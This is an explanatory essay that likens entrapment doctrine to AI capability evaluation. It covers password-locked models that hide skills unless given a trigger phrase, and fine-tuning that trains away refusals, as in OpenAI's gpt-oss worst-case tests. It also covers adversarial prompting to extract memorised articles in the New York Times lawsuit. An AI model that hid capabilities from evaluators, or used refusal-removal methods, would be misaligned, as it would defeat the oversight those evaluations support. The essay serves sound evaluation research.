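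A jury convicted both men. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reheard the case en banc (with all its judges) and ordered acquittals, six to five. In *United States v. Hollingsworth*, Judge Richard Posner (1994) agreed that the men had been willing, but argued that predisposition has "positional as well as dispositional force", meaning that a defendant must also have the training, experience, job or acquaintances that make it likely a real criminal would have drawn him into the crime if the agents hadn't. Posner relied on a phrase from Jacobson's case about a law-abiding person who would probably have stayed out of trouble "if left to his own devices".

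The judges asked the government's lawyer to imagine a man who would happily counterfeit money but doesn't know how. Agents buy him a printer, paper and ink, hire his staff and set everything up so that he only has to press a button, then pay him $10,000 for the notes. The lawyer admitted that this man would have a strong entrapment defence despite agreeing at once.

But Posner didn't think that lacking the means was enough to show entrapment. Suppose Pickard had already planned to smuggle weapons to Cuba and only needed a boat, and an agent gave him the address of a boat dealer. He would be guilty, because he had worked out the crime himself and someone else could easily have told him where to buy a boat. Anyone can wire money, but getting into the laundering business takes criminal contacts, financial skill or access to foreign banks. Pickard and Hollingsworth, whom Posner called "objectively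 harmless", had none of these, and their company was about to fold.

In his dissent, Judge John Coffey portrayed the pair as much less helpless. Pickard had been the one to suggest splitting up the cash. He claimed to have a light that detected phone taps, patted Rothrock down for a hidden microphone, told him that an investigator would have to check his background and used the trade's slang. Judge Frank Easterbrook pointed out that the police mostly catch bumblers, and that inexperience is no defence. He thought Pickard could have entered the booming market in currency crime without the government, as people with less intelligence and money had done.

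Judge Kenneth Ripple objected that courts had always treated readiness as evidence of predisposition, not as something prosecutors had to prove separately. He worried that the ruling would give "arrest insurance" to an occasional drug dealer who happened to be disorganized when an agent called.

Coffey's evidence shows that Pickard was willing, but it reveals fairly little about his position, because searching a customer for microphones doesn't show that he could have found another customer. Easterbrook's argument is more damaging, because if amateurs often get into money laundering, Pickard might have managed it too. The prosecution offered little evidence about how real launderers find work, which helped the defendants because the prosecution had the burden of proof.

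### Who followed Posner

The Ninth Circuit refused to adopt the positional requirement in *United States v. Thickstun* (1997). Charlot Thickstun owed $476,000 in taxes, interest and penalties, and had offered a tax agent $5,000, in two payments, to erase the debt. Judge Eugene Wright held that ability to commit a crime may be evidence of predisposition but isn't a separate element. He read Jacobson's case as a ruling about improper persuasion. He also argued that a positional requirement makes no sense for bribery, because nobody can bribe an official without the official's cooperation.

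A panel of the Fifth Circuit followed Posner in *United States v. Knox* (1997). A preacher and his financial adviser had laundered money in a government sting, and Judge Harold DeMoss found that prosecutors hadn't shown the preacher was likely to launder money without the government. A year later the full Fifth Circuit threw out that part of the ruling. It said it couldn't address the positional question because the preacher's lawyers had never raised it, though Preis's *Witch Doctors and Battleship Stalkers* describes the court as rejecting Posner's approach.

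The law professor Richard McAdams (2007), in *Reforming Entrapment Doctrine in United States v Hollingsworth*, defends Posner's rule as policy, though he finds it hard to read into Jacobson's case. He argues that a person's risk of offending depends on both preferences and opportunities, so if the defence is meant to spare people who wouldn't otherwise offend, courts should consider a lack of opportunity as well as a lack of inclination. In response to Wright's point about bribery, McAdams says that a person needs only money to be in a position to offer a bribe.

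McAdams also extends the market test proposed by Allen and colleagues, under which agents may offer no more than a real criminal would. He would ask whether a real criminal would have made that offer to this particular defendant. A building owner who wants to burn down his property for the insurance won't pay the going rate to a beginner, because a badly disguised arson could send the owner to prison. An agent who offers a beginner that rate is therefore making an offer that no real criminal would make.

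McAdams then raises a case that is awkward for his own side. Hemant Lakhani agreed to sell missiles to a man he believed was a terrorist planning to shoot down passenger planes. The man worked for the FBI. Lakhani couldn't find a missile in nearly a year, so Russian undercover agents sold him a launcher that didn't work. He was sentenced to 47 years, but under Posner's test he might have had a defence. McAdams suggests that courts could require position for nonviolent crimes and drop the requirement for violent ones. This seems sensible if the aim is to prevent harm, because even a small chance that Lakhani would find a real supplier was worth worrying about.

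### Mayfield and the probability of a crime

The Seventh Circuit returned to the meaning of predisposition in the case of Leslie Mayfield, who had served a long sentence for crimes including an armed carjacking. In 2009 he met Jeffrey Potts, an informant, at a temporary job. By Mayfield's account, Potts pressed him daily to help rob a stash house, where dealers store drugs, and he kept refusing. The stash house didn't exist. When Mayfield's car was damaged, Potts gave him $180 for repairs. Potts later pointed to Mayfield's old gang tattoo and mentioned his own ties to the gang, which Mayfield took as a threat about the debt. Mayfield agreed that day. Agents later arrested him with a crew, several guns and two bulletproof vests.

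The trial judge didn't allow Mayfield to argue entrapment and sentenced him to 322 months in prison. The full appeals court ordered a new trial. Judge Diane Sykes (2014), in *United States v. Mayfield*, agreed with most other appeals courts that an offer on the usual terms isn't inducement. She described predisposition as "chiefly probabilistic, not psychological". She based this on Sherman's case, where an old criminal record wasn't enough to prove predisposition, and Jacobson's, where an inclination wasn't enough.

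Sykes also repeated Posner's point that the stronger the inducement, the less it means when someone gives in. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of predisposed people accept an ordinary offer, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. A predisposed person is then 18 times as likely to accept. If 95 percent of the predisposed and 80 percent of the others agree after weeks of pressure, a predisposed person is only about 1.2 times as likely to agree, so a jury can infer very little from the fact that someone did.

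### The bottle and the factory log

These cases suggest a way to interpret a prompt that contains part of the answer. Suppose a tester copies the ingredient list from a bottle made by the lemonade company with the secret recipe, pastes it into a chatbot and asks for the quantities and method. The chatbot gives the exact recipe. It might have failed without the list, which the tester supplied as Shapiro supplied his chemical. But a thief could read the bottle too, so the tester can fairly report that the chatbot gives the recipe to anyone who has bought the lemonade.

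A second tester, who works for the company, pastes in a factory log that lists the mixing steps and the ingredients of each 1,000-litre batch: 80 litres of lemon juice, 60 kilograms of sugar, 5 kilograms of honey, and water for the rest. She asks for a recipe for one litre. The chatbot answers with 80 millilitres of juice, 60 grams of sugar and 5 grams of honey. It has only divided by a thousand, which is roughly equivalent to the counterfeiter pressing the button. Only insiders have the log, and they hardly need a chatbot to use it. The tester has shown that the chatbot is willing to help and can do arithmetic, but not that it could help an outsider discover the recipe.

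Many prompts fall between these two. A tester who pastes in a chapter from an expensive textbook on soft drinks may be helping no more than someone who gives a smuggler the address of a boat dealer, since a determined thief could buy the book. Brennan's compromise would help here, because a tester who claims that a model is dangerous could list each thing she supplied and show where a real user would get it.

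### Where the comparison breaks

The entrapment defence is meant to protect people from unfair punishment, while an evaluation is meant to forecast risk, so mistakes have different consequences. Pickard went free partly because prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was predisposed. An evaluator who doesn't know whether thieves can get the factory log should say so rather than call the chatbot harmless. If the possible harm is severe, as with Lakhani's missiles, she may want to recommend precautions anyway.

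For the same reason, a tester's outrageous conduct doesn't justify throwing out a finding of capability. Posner's and Sykes's approach carries over better because they also tried to estimate what would probably have happened without the agents.

Courts also consider who did the tempting. Mayfield would have had no entrapment defence if a private criminal had pressured him in the same way. Stewart thought this showed that the defence must be about controlling the government, since a defendant is no more innocent when his tempter is a government agent. An evaluator has no reason to make this distinction, so threats and false emergencies belong in the test if a real attacker would use them.

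Unlike Pickard, a model doesn't have a fixed position, because its users bring their own contacts, documents and skills. A chatbot that is useless to a stranger may be quite helpful to someone who works for a rival lemonade company. A user may also get a missing ingredient from another chatbot, or from the same one in an earlier conversation. Evaluators who remove everything the tester supplied should check whether the model would have supplied it if asked.

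No court could rerun May 1990 without Rothrock's call to see what Pickard would have done, so eleven judges had to guess, and they split six to five. The tester with the factory log can make that comparison by deleting one sentence and running the prompt again.

Deleting a sentence also shortens the prompt and may leave other sentences referring to nothing, so she should try replacing it with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. Two hints may also overlap. If the prompt contains both "the stuff bees make" and "a jar from the hive", deleting either one may change nothing, and she could wrongly conclude that neither mattered, so she also needs to delete both together.

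Suppose the chatbot gives the right recipe 95 times out of 100 with the log and twice without it. The log clearly made the difference, but she can't tell from the reruns how many thieves could get hold of such a log.

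## Password-locked models and whether fine-tuning uncovers or teaches

A tester who suspects that one sentence of her prompt supplied the answer can delete that sentence and run the prompt again. Fine-tuning is harder to undo because it changes the model. Suppose she asks a chatbot for the lemonade company's secret recipe and gets a vague answer about lemons and sugar. She fine-tunes the chatbot on fifty recipes, asks again, and gets all eight steps, including adding honey. If the company's recipe was one of the fifty, she probably taught it to the chatbot. If all fifty were for soup, the chatbot must have known about the honey already, and the training only got it to answer properly.

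A tester can find out whether fine-tuning taught a model a secret recipe by searching the training examples for it, but this doesn't work for a general skill like programming. An example of good code shows the model that the tester wants good code, and it also teaches a little programming. If the model programs better afterwards, the tester can't easily tell which effect caused the improvement.

### A model with a known secret

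In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this problem by building models that perform a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. Because the researchers hid the skill themselves, they know it is there and can measure how much of it an elicitation method recovers without the password.

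They say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't effectively provide the capability, would make the model exhibit it. For translating French words into English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French-English dictionary isn't. A capability is hidden from an evaluator if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but she doesn't know that prompt. This rules out the pasted lemonade recipe more simply than Harding and Sharadin's account does, since nobody has to ask whether the model was trying, though someone still has to decide how many dictionary entries a reasonable prompt may contain.

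To hide the ability to program, the researchers first fine-tuned a version of the language model Deepseek with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on GPT-4's solutions to coding problems, which produced a model that was strong at coding. They also fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate the strong model, which it did badly. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original Deepseek model to answer like the strong model if the prompt contained the password and like Pythia otherwise.

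The password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", appeared at both ends of the prompt. In 80 percent of the examples with poor answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model had to learn to respond to one particular sentence rather than any odd remark. The researchers locked other models in much the same way on competition mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and explaining errors in code.

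### How few examples it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the skill must have been there already. As a rough check, Pythia-1B was still bad at coding after training on the strong programmer's solutions to about 380 problems. Pythia-1B is a smaller model, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result suggests that the demonstrations alone did not supply the skill.

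When the researchers locked a model on both coding and mathematics, training it on demonstrations from one subject also restored its performance on the other, even if each had its own password. Code examples contain very little about solving competition mathematics problems, so it is hard to explain this result as teaching. The researchers suggest that the general idea of a correct answer is more prominent in the model than the idea of a correct answer in one subject.

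As a sanity check, they fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's own poor answers. Surprisingly, correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Poor answers can hardly have taught the models to give good ones, so the training must have weakened the lock. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but evaluators should keep in mind that a model can improve after training on examples that contain nothing useful.

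Fine-tuning didn't always recover the locked models' full ability. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, which made many mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama but often much worse than they did with the password, however many demonstrations they received. An evaluator would have the same problem if a model's hidden ability exceeded that of the people writing the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and they think their result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from such a test.

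Good demonstrations can also fail if they don't suit the model. On the code-explanation task, training on the reference explanations never brought the locked model up to its performance with the password, but training on the strong model's own explanations nearly did.

### Rewards without demonstrations

When evaluators can recognise a good answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful outputs instead of showing it what to do. Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this fifty times. In another method, they compared pairs of the model's answers and trained it towards the better one.

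Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and code explanation. They did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, because Pythia is so bad at mathematics that there were few correct solutions to reward. When the researchers locked a model into writing random text, reinforcement learning had almost no correct answers to reward. Failing to recover a skill this way is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. The results may also be too optimistic about real models. Pythia had trained on good answers before the locked model imitated it, so some of its attempts succeeded, but a real model with a hidden skill might never produce a correct answer.

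The training method alone doesn't show whether a model has learned something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that we can't assume demonstrations only bring out old skills or that reinforcement learning discovers new ones. Good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it wouldn't have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more common.

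### Stronger locks, and skills that nobody hid

One objection to these experiments is that the researchers added the locks at the end, by fine-tuning, so a little more fine-tuning might remove them. A skill hidden for some other reason could be much harder to bring out.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with models of only 18 million parameters, which had to apply a series of simple functions to a row of four digits. Without the password, a locked model was supposed to skip half of the 32 functions. The researchers locked some models by fine-tuning and trained others from scratch in the locked state. The models trained from scratch took two to four times as much data to unlock, but the amount was still small. This is somewhat reassuring, although manipulating digits is very different from designing a cyberattack.

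Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built password-locked models that were harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could still recover the hidden ability, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, could not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning unlocked them. An auditor limited to prompting might well have concluded that these models couldn't program.

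In all of these experiments, researchers hid the skill on purpose. Park and colleagues found that a gap between having an ability and showing it can also arise on its own during training. When asked for small blue circles, their image models at first drew something close to one of the classes they had trained on. Later in training, their outputs abruptly began moving toward the right combination. The models acquired the hidden ability at about that point, well before ordinary input would bring it out.

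Park and colleagues divide training into two phases, in which the model first acquires a hidden ability and then learns to use it on request. If language models also learn this way, which they offer only as a hypothesis, then some of what developers call training is already elicitation. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model between the two phases would be completing training that the developer had started.

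Experiments on ordinary language models have found similarly quick gains. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on as few as 29 worked examples from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons step by step, recovered substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved slightly or got worse. Since the models came from the same family, the largest probably had some ability before fine-tuning that the smaller ones lacked.

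To check whether the bigger model learned more from the examples simply because it had more parameters to train, the researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model again through a small add-on with 0.03 percent as many trainable parameters, and it still improved a lot.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Closing 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, a hundred of them can store at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text. That is too little space for a chemistry course but enough for an instruction to answer in a certain way. Some of the gap may have come from lacking such an instruction, since a pretrained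 model can fail a test by answering in the wrong format.

### Loss as bits

The number of training examples is an imprecise measure of how much a model was taught, because one long mathematical proof contains more information than a hundred yes-or-no answers. Prompt length is a similarly imprecise measure of what a tester supplied, which is relevant to *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, where the prompts contained text from the newspaper. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) proposes measuring how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples.

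The measure starts from the loss, which shows how badly a model predicted the right answer. If the model gave the right answer a probability p, its loss in bits is −log₂ p. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and about 0.1 bits for 93 percent. With an ideal code, the loss is also the average length of the shortest message that would tell the answer to someone with the same model.

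Donoway and colleagues explain the next step with a story about Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice has a set of questions and their answers, or labels, while Bob has only the questions. She wants him to end up with the same fine-tuned model she has. Sending him billions of parameters would take a lot of data, so she sends the labels one at a time, using the model's predictions to shorten each message. After each label, they both train their copies on it, which keeps the copies identical. The messages get shorter as the model improves, and their total length is the number of bits used to encode the labels.

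Part of that cost has nothing to do with learning. Some answers remain hard to predict even for the finished model, and Alice would have to spend bits on them anyway. Donoway and colleagues therefore estimate what it would cost to send the same number of new labels with the finished model, and subtract it. The result is the excess description length:

**excess description length = total loss on the n training labels − n × final test loss**

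The first term uses the loss on each label before the model has trained on it. The final test loss is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models each train on ten labels, and both finish with a test loss of 0.1 bits per label. Model A's loss is 1 bit on each of the first two labels and 0.1 bits on each of the other eight, for a total of 2.8 bits. Encoding ten new labels with the finished model would take 10 × 0.1 = 1 bit, so Model A's excess description length is 2.8 − 1 = 1.8 bits. Model B's loss falls evenly from 1 bit on the first label to 0.1 bits on the tenth, for a total of 5.5 bits, so its excess description length is 5.5 − 1 = 4.5 bits.

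Both models started at a loss of 1 bit and ended at 0.1, so a simple before-and-after test would show no difference between them. But Model A could do the task after two labels, while Model B was still learning at the ninth. This makes it more likely that Model A already had the skill.

### The toy models

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases to show how the measure behaves. In the first, the labels are random. Suppose someone marks lemonade recipes "good" or "bad" by tossing a coin. Each label takes 1 bit to encode, and new labels still take 1 bit after training, so ten labels have an expected excess description length of 10 − 10 = 0. The model might memorise all ten labels, but that wouldn't help it predict the next toss. Researchers can use this as a control by shuffling the labels of a real dataset and checking that the measure drops to about zero.

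Suppose instead that a chatbot has eight equally likely recipes for the lemonade, and only one contains honey. It gives the answer "yes, it contains honey" a probability of one eighth, so learning that the answer is yes provides 3 bits of information and leaves a single recipe. Donoway and colleagues use this kind of case to explain why elicitation can be so quick. A pretrained model may already have a few possible ways to respond to a task and need an example only to choose between them. For instance, it could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example would show which kind of answer the user wants.

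On average, a label can't carry more information about the underlying rule than the label's own average surprise, so they overstate the point when they write that it can. In the honey example, the answer would be no seven times out of eight, and each no would rule out only one recipe, so the average answer carries about half a bit. A well-chosen or lucky example can reveal a lot, though a typical one may reveal very little.

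The measure can also hide an important new skill if that skill applies only to rare inputs. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the loss by 5 bits on every question about one dangerous laboratory technique, and such questions make up 1 percent of the test. The average loss falls by only 0.05 bits. An evaluator who looks only at the average could miss that the model has become much better on the one topic she was worried about, so she should test those questions separately.

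Some tasks require many separate pieces of knowledge. Donoway and colleagues compare learning them to collecting a set of coupons, where each example reveals one piece at random. For such tasks, a rise and then a fall in the excess description length per example indicates teaching. With 100 pieces, it rises until the model has seen about 179 examples, which cover roughly 83 of the pieces, and then falls because most new examples repeat what the model already knows.

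The last toy model concerns format. If every correct answer begins with "The answer is", a model quickly learns to write those words and its loss drops sharply, even if it cannot answer questions on the subject. For the first few examples, fine-tuning that teaches a new ability can therefore look as if it is uncovering an existing one. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

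### Telling eliciting from teaching

These cases suggest that an evaluator should fine-tune the model on datasets of several sizes and measure how the excess description length per example changes as the dataset grows. According to Donoway and colleagues, it falls steadily if the training elicits a skill, because each further example adds less, but it may rise at first if the training teaches one. Eliciting a skill should also take far fewer bits in total than teaching one for the same improvement in performance.

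Models A and B show why the evaluator needs more than one training-set size. If she had stopped after five labels, she would have seen that Model A's test loss was already 0.1 and Model B's was still 0.6.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **After 5 labels:** total loss | 2.3 bits | 4.0 bits |
| Final test loss | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Excess description length | 1.8 bits | 1.0 bit |
| Per label | 0.36 | 0.20 |
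| **After 10 labels:** total loss | 2.8 bits | 5.5 bits |
| Final test loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Excess description length | 1.8 bits | 4.5 bits |
| Per label | 0.18 | 0.45 |

After five labels, Model B has the lower number because it hasn't learned much yet. An evaluator who took a low number as a sign of hidden ability would pick the wrong model. Only the second measurement shows that Model A's figure per label is falling while Model B's is rising. A low number could also mean that the labels were random, that the new skill applies to rare questions, or that the model was openly good at the task before training. So the evaluator also needs to look at how much performance improved.

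Donoway and colleagues preview the experiments of a companion paper, which tested Llama, Qwen and other models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. The predicted patterns appeared across these models, and shuffling the labels brought the measure close to zero. In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. Fine-tuning that had looked like teaching now looked like eliciting, and the amount of information involved fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This resembles locking a skill behind a password, because in both cases the researchers know what the model could do before the test.

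*Bits That Count*, which appears to be that companion paper, reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance when the model already has the skill. Teaching a model the skill to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. The experiments also covered reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

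Donoway and colleagues also found that methods that train only a small set of parameters start to do worse than full fine-tuning when the information per trainable parameter passes a threshold. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for eliciting and more than 1 bit for teaching. They don't yet have a theory that explains these values.

The measure depends on the training procedure, so a badly chosen learning rate could make an old skill look new. It also tracks predictions rather than success at the task. In the experiment with 29 worked examples, the smaller Qwen models got better at predicting held-out text while their reasoning barely improved or got worse, so the measure could register learning where an evaluator sees no gain in ability. The theory covers fine-tuning on labelled examples but not yet reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used in its best-known test of an open model.

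### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Developers of earlier open models had often estimated the danger by measuring how frequently the released version refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are a poor guide to what a model can do once an attacker has trained the refusals away. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

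Redwood Research describes two common ways to elicit a dangerous ability: prompting a model that no longer refuses, and fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task itself. OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals and also trained the model on the tasks. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but without the resources to build such a model from scratch.

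OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. For biology, OpenAI then trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it a mixture of public and internal datasets. OpenAI also tried to teach it to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the task on which it had trailed human experts most in early experiments. Another OpenAI model, o3, inserted errors into protocols from the internet, and gpt-oss practised finding them.

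The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned one scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser, so the model didn't necessarily learn all of that biology during fine-tuning. Removing a refusal uncovers what a model can already do. The browser supplies outside information, but an attacker could easily get one without OpenAI's help, as with the chemical in Russell's case.

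The clearest attempt at teaching had a more modest result. After practising on the altered protocols, gpt-oss was still below the expert baseline for finding mistakes. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

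Cybersecurity training achieved even less. Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. They blocked web pages that contained solutions or the hidden strings so that the model couldn't look them up. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. In larger simulated networks, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints.

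The difference between the two subjects fits their explanation for biology. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of the runs, and it found something helpful by browsing in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues think further training did little because gpt-oss had already received a lot of training in carrying out tasks. They also tried demonstrations from a stronger model and several ways of choosing among repeated attempts, but none added more than four percentage points.

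OpenAI's framework for tracking severe risks labels a model "High" if, for example, it would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach this level in either subject, even after the fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues also found that on most biology tests another open model already performed about as well as the released gpt-oss. They hadn't fine-tuned the other models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

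"Worst case" overstates what the experiment tested. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small, with no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, and that their tools were basic. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, and an attacker could try to put it back. The researchers had some evidence that restoring ordinary biology data wouldn't help much. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, another of its models, and the two performed about equally well on biology tests. But that comparison doesn't show how much the hazardous documents would add.

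### Why teaching counts when the weights are open

If a model is available only through its developer's website, it makes sense to ask what users can get from it by prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues designed their definition of possessing a capability for that situation, and they say it leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out. If the developer doesn't let users train the model, they mostly can't get it to perform a skill that takes ten thousand expert examples to teach.

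Users can teach an open-weight model new skills themselves, and the developer can't withdraw the model once it is released. An evaluator who had to teach gpt-oss a dangerous skill therefore couldn't dismiss the result on the grounds that the skill came from her training data. She would have to ask whether an attacker could get similar data, and at what cost, much as Posner asked whether Pickard could have found another customer.

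The difference between eliciting a skill and teaching it remains useful here. Donoway and colleagues point out that someone with few resources may be able to elicit a hidden skill, whereas having to teach it creates a higher and more predictable barrier. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have, so they regard their results as closer to an upper bound on how much the model could help a novice.

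But the novice may not have to do the training. People have already removed the refusals from other open models and posted the "uncensored" versions online. If an expert spent a million dollars teaching gpt-oss a dangerous skill and posted the result, a novice could download it and use the skill with an ordinary prompt.

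## The New York Times v. OpenAI and prompts that contain the text

A tester can also give a model an answer without training it, by putting the answer in the prompt. OpenAI accused The New York Times of something close to this. In December 2023 the newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT, and its complaint included more than a hundred examples of OpenAI's models reproducing Times articles or summarising them in detail.

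*OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’* (Metz, 2024) reports that OpenAI, in a January 2024 blog post, blamed the exact quotations on a "rare bug". In February, the company asked the court to dismiss parts of the lawsuit and alleged that the Times had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products. In the motion, quoted in The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to hack OpenAI's models*, OpenAI said that producing the examples took tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and relied on deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. Even then, OpenAI said, the testers "had to feed the tool portions of the very articles" they wanted it to reproduce.

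In March, The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants’ Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024) called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false". The newspaper's lawyers said the Times had simply prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles, and had needed to because OpenAI doesn't disclose what it trains on.

In both accounts, the prompts contained the beginnings of articles. OpenAI objects that the testers supplied this text and that they made tens of thousands of attempts. These are separate objections and need different answers.

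### Prompt, output and source

It is unusually easy to work out who supplied a piece of copied text, because anyone can lay the prompt, the output and the original article side by side. If words in the output also appear in the prompt, the tester may have supplied them. If the rest of the output matches a long stretch of the article, the model almost certainly learned that stretch in training, provided it couldn't look the article up on the web. (ChatGPT gained a browsing feature in May 2023, so this proviso matters.)

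Making many attempts doesn't supply the text. Suppose a model has never seen an article but can guess each next word correctly half the time, which is generous. Its chance of getting 100 words in a row is ½¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, so 50,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. But its chance of getting 16 words in a row is 1 in 65,536, so 50,000 attempts would produce a match that short slightly more often than not. A tester who reports a short match should therefore say how many times she tried.

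The opening sentences supply only the part of the article that the tester typed. If she pastes in two sentences and the model returns the next ten, the prompt does not account for those ten. The two sentences also identify the article she wants, much as a title would.

So even if OpenAI's accusations are all true, they do little to show that its models hadn't memorised the articles. They are more relevant to how often ChatGPT would reproduce an article for an ordinary user.

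### Twenty million chats

In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed some claims on OpenAI's motion and let the main ones continue. OpenAI had argued that the Times sued too late over the company's older models. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), Stein found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the newspaper knew, or should have known, about the alleged copying before December 27, 2020.

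Stein also let the claim of contributory infringement proceed, which means helping someone else, here ChatGPT's users, to infringe a copyright. OpenAI had said that people don't use its products to get Times articles in practice, while the Times had cited reports of readers using ChatGPT to get around paywalls. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) explains that Stein also rejected the argument that ChatGPT's substantial lawful uses defeated the claim, partly because the case was at such an early stage.

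The newspaper asked OpenAI for chats to find out what real users do. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion chats and later 20 million. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy, but it lost and handed over the 20 million with identifying details removed.

In September 2026 OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its expert searched the 20 million chats for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or about one per 833,000 chats. Experts for the Times and the Daily News newspapers, which had also sued, found nearly the same rate. The longest copied passages were 29 and 43 words long.

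OpenAI's expert also ran two experiments. In the first, he asked the models about 710 randomly chosen works and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. In the second, he tried to make the models copy 19 works, using over 9,400 adversarial prompts, and recovered an average of 2.3 percent of each work's content. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some on models that the public can't use. By OpenAI's account, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and on average less than 4.4 percent of those works' text.

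These results are fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT rarely reproduces old news articles for its users. They are weaker evidence about what the models have memorised, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for old articles, and the zero in 68,000 may partly reflect refusals. Small percentages can also amount to a lot of copying. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, a billion chats would contain about 1,200 copied passages, and 2.6 percent of a million articles is 26,000.

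According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the publishers asked the court in July 2026 to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. If chats with copied articles were more likely to be deleted, the 20 million chats would understate the rate of copying.

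Stein dismissed further claims in August 2026. The main remaining issue is fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. OpenAI argues that training is "transformative", meaning it uses the articles for a new purpose, and cites the rarity of verbatim copies in support. The publishers argue that neither the training nor ChatGPT's use of articles it retrieves from the web is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

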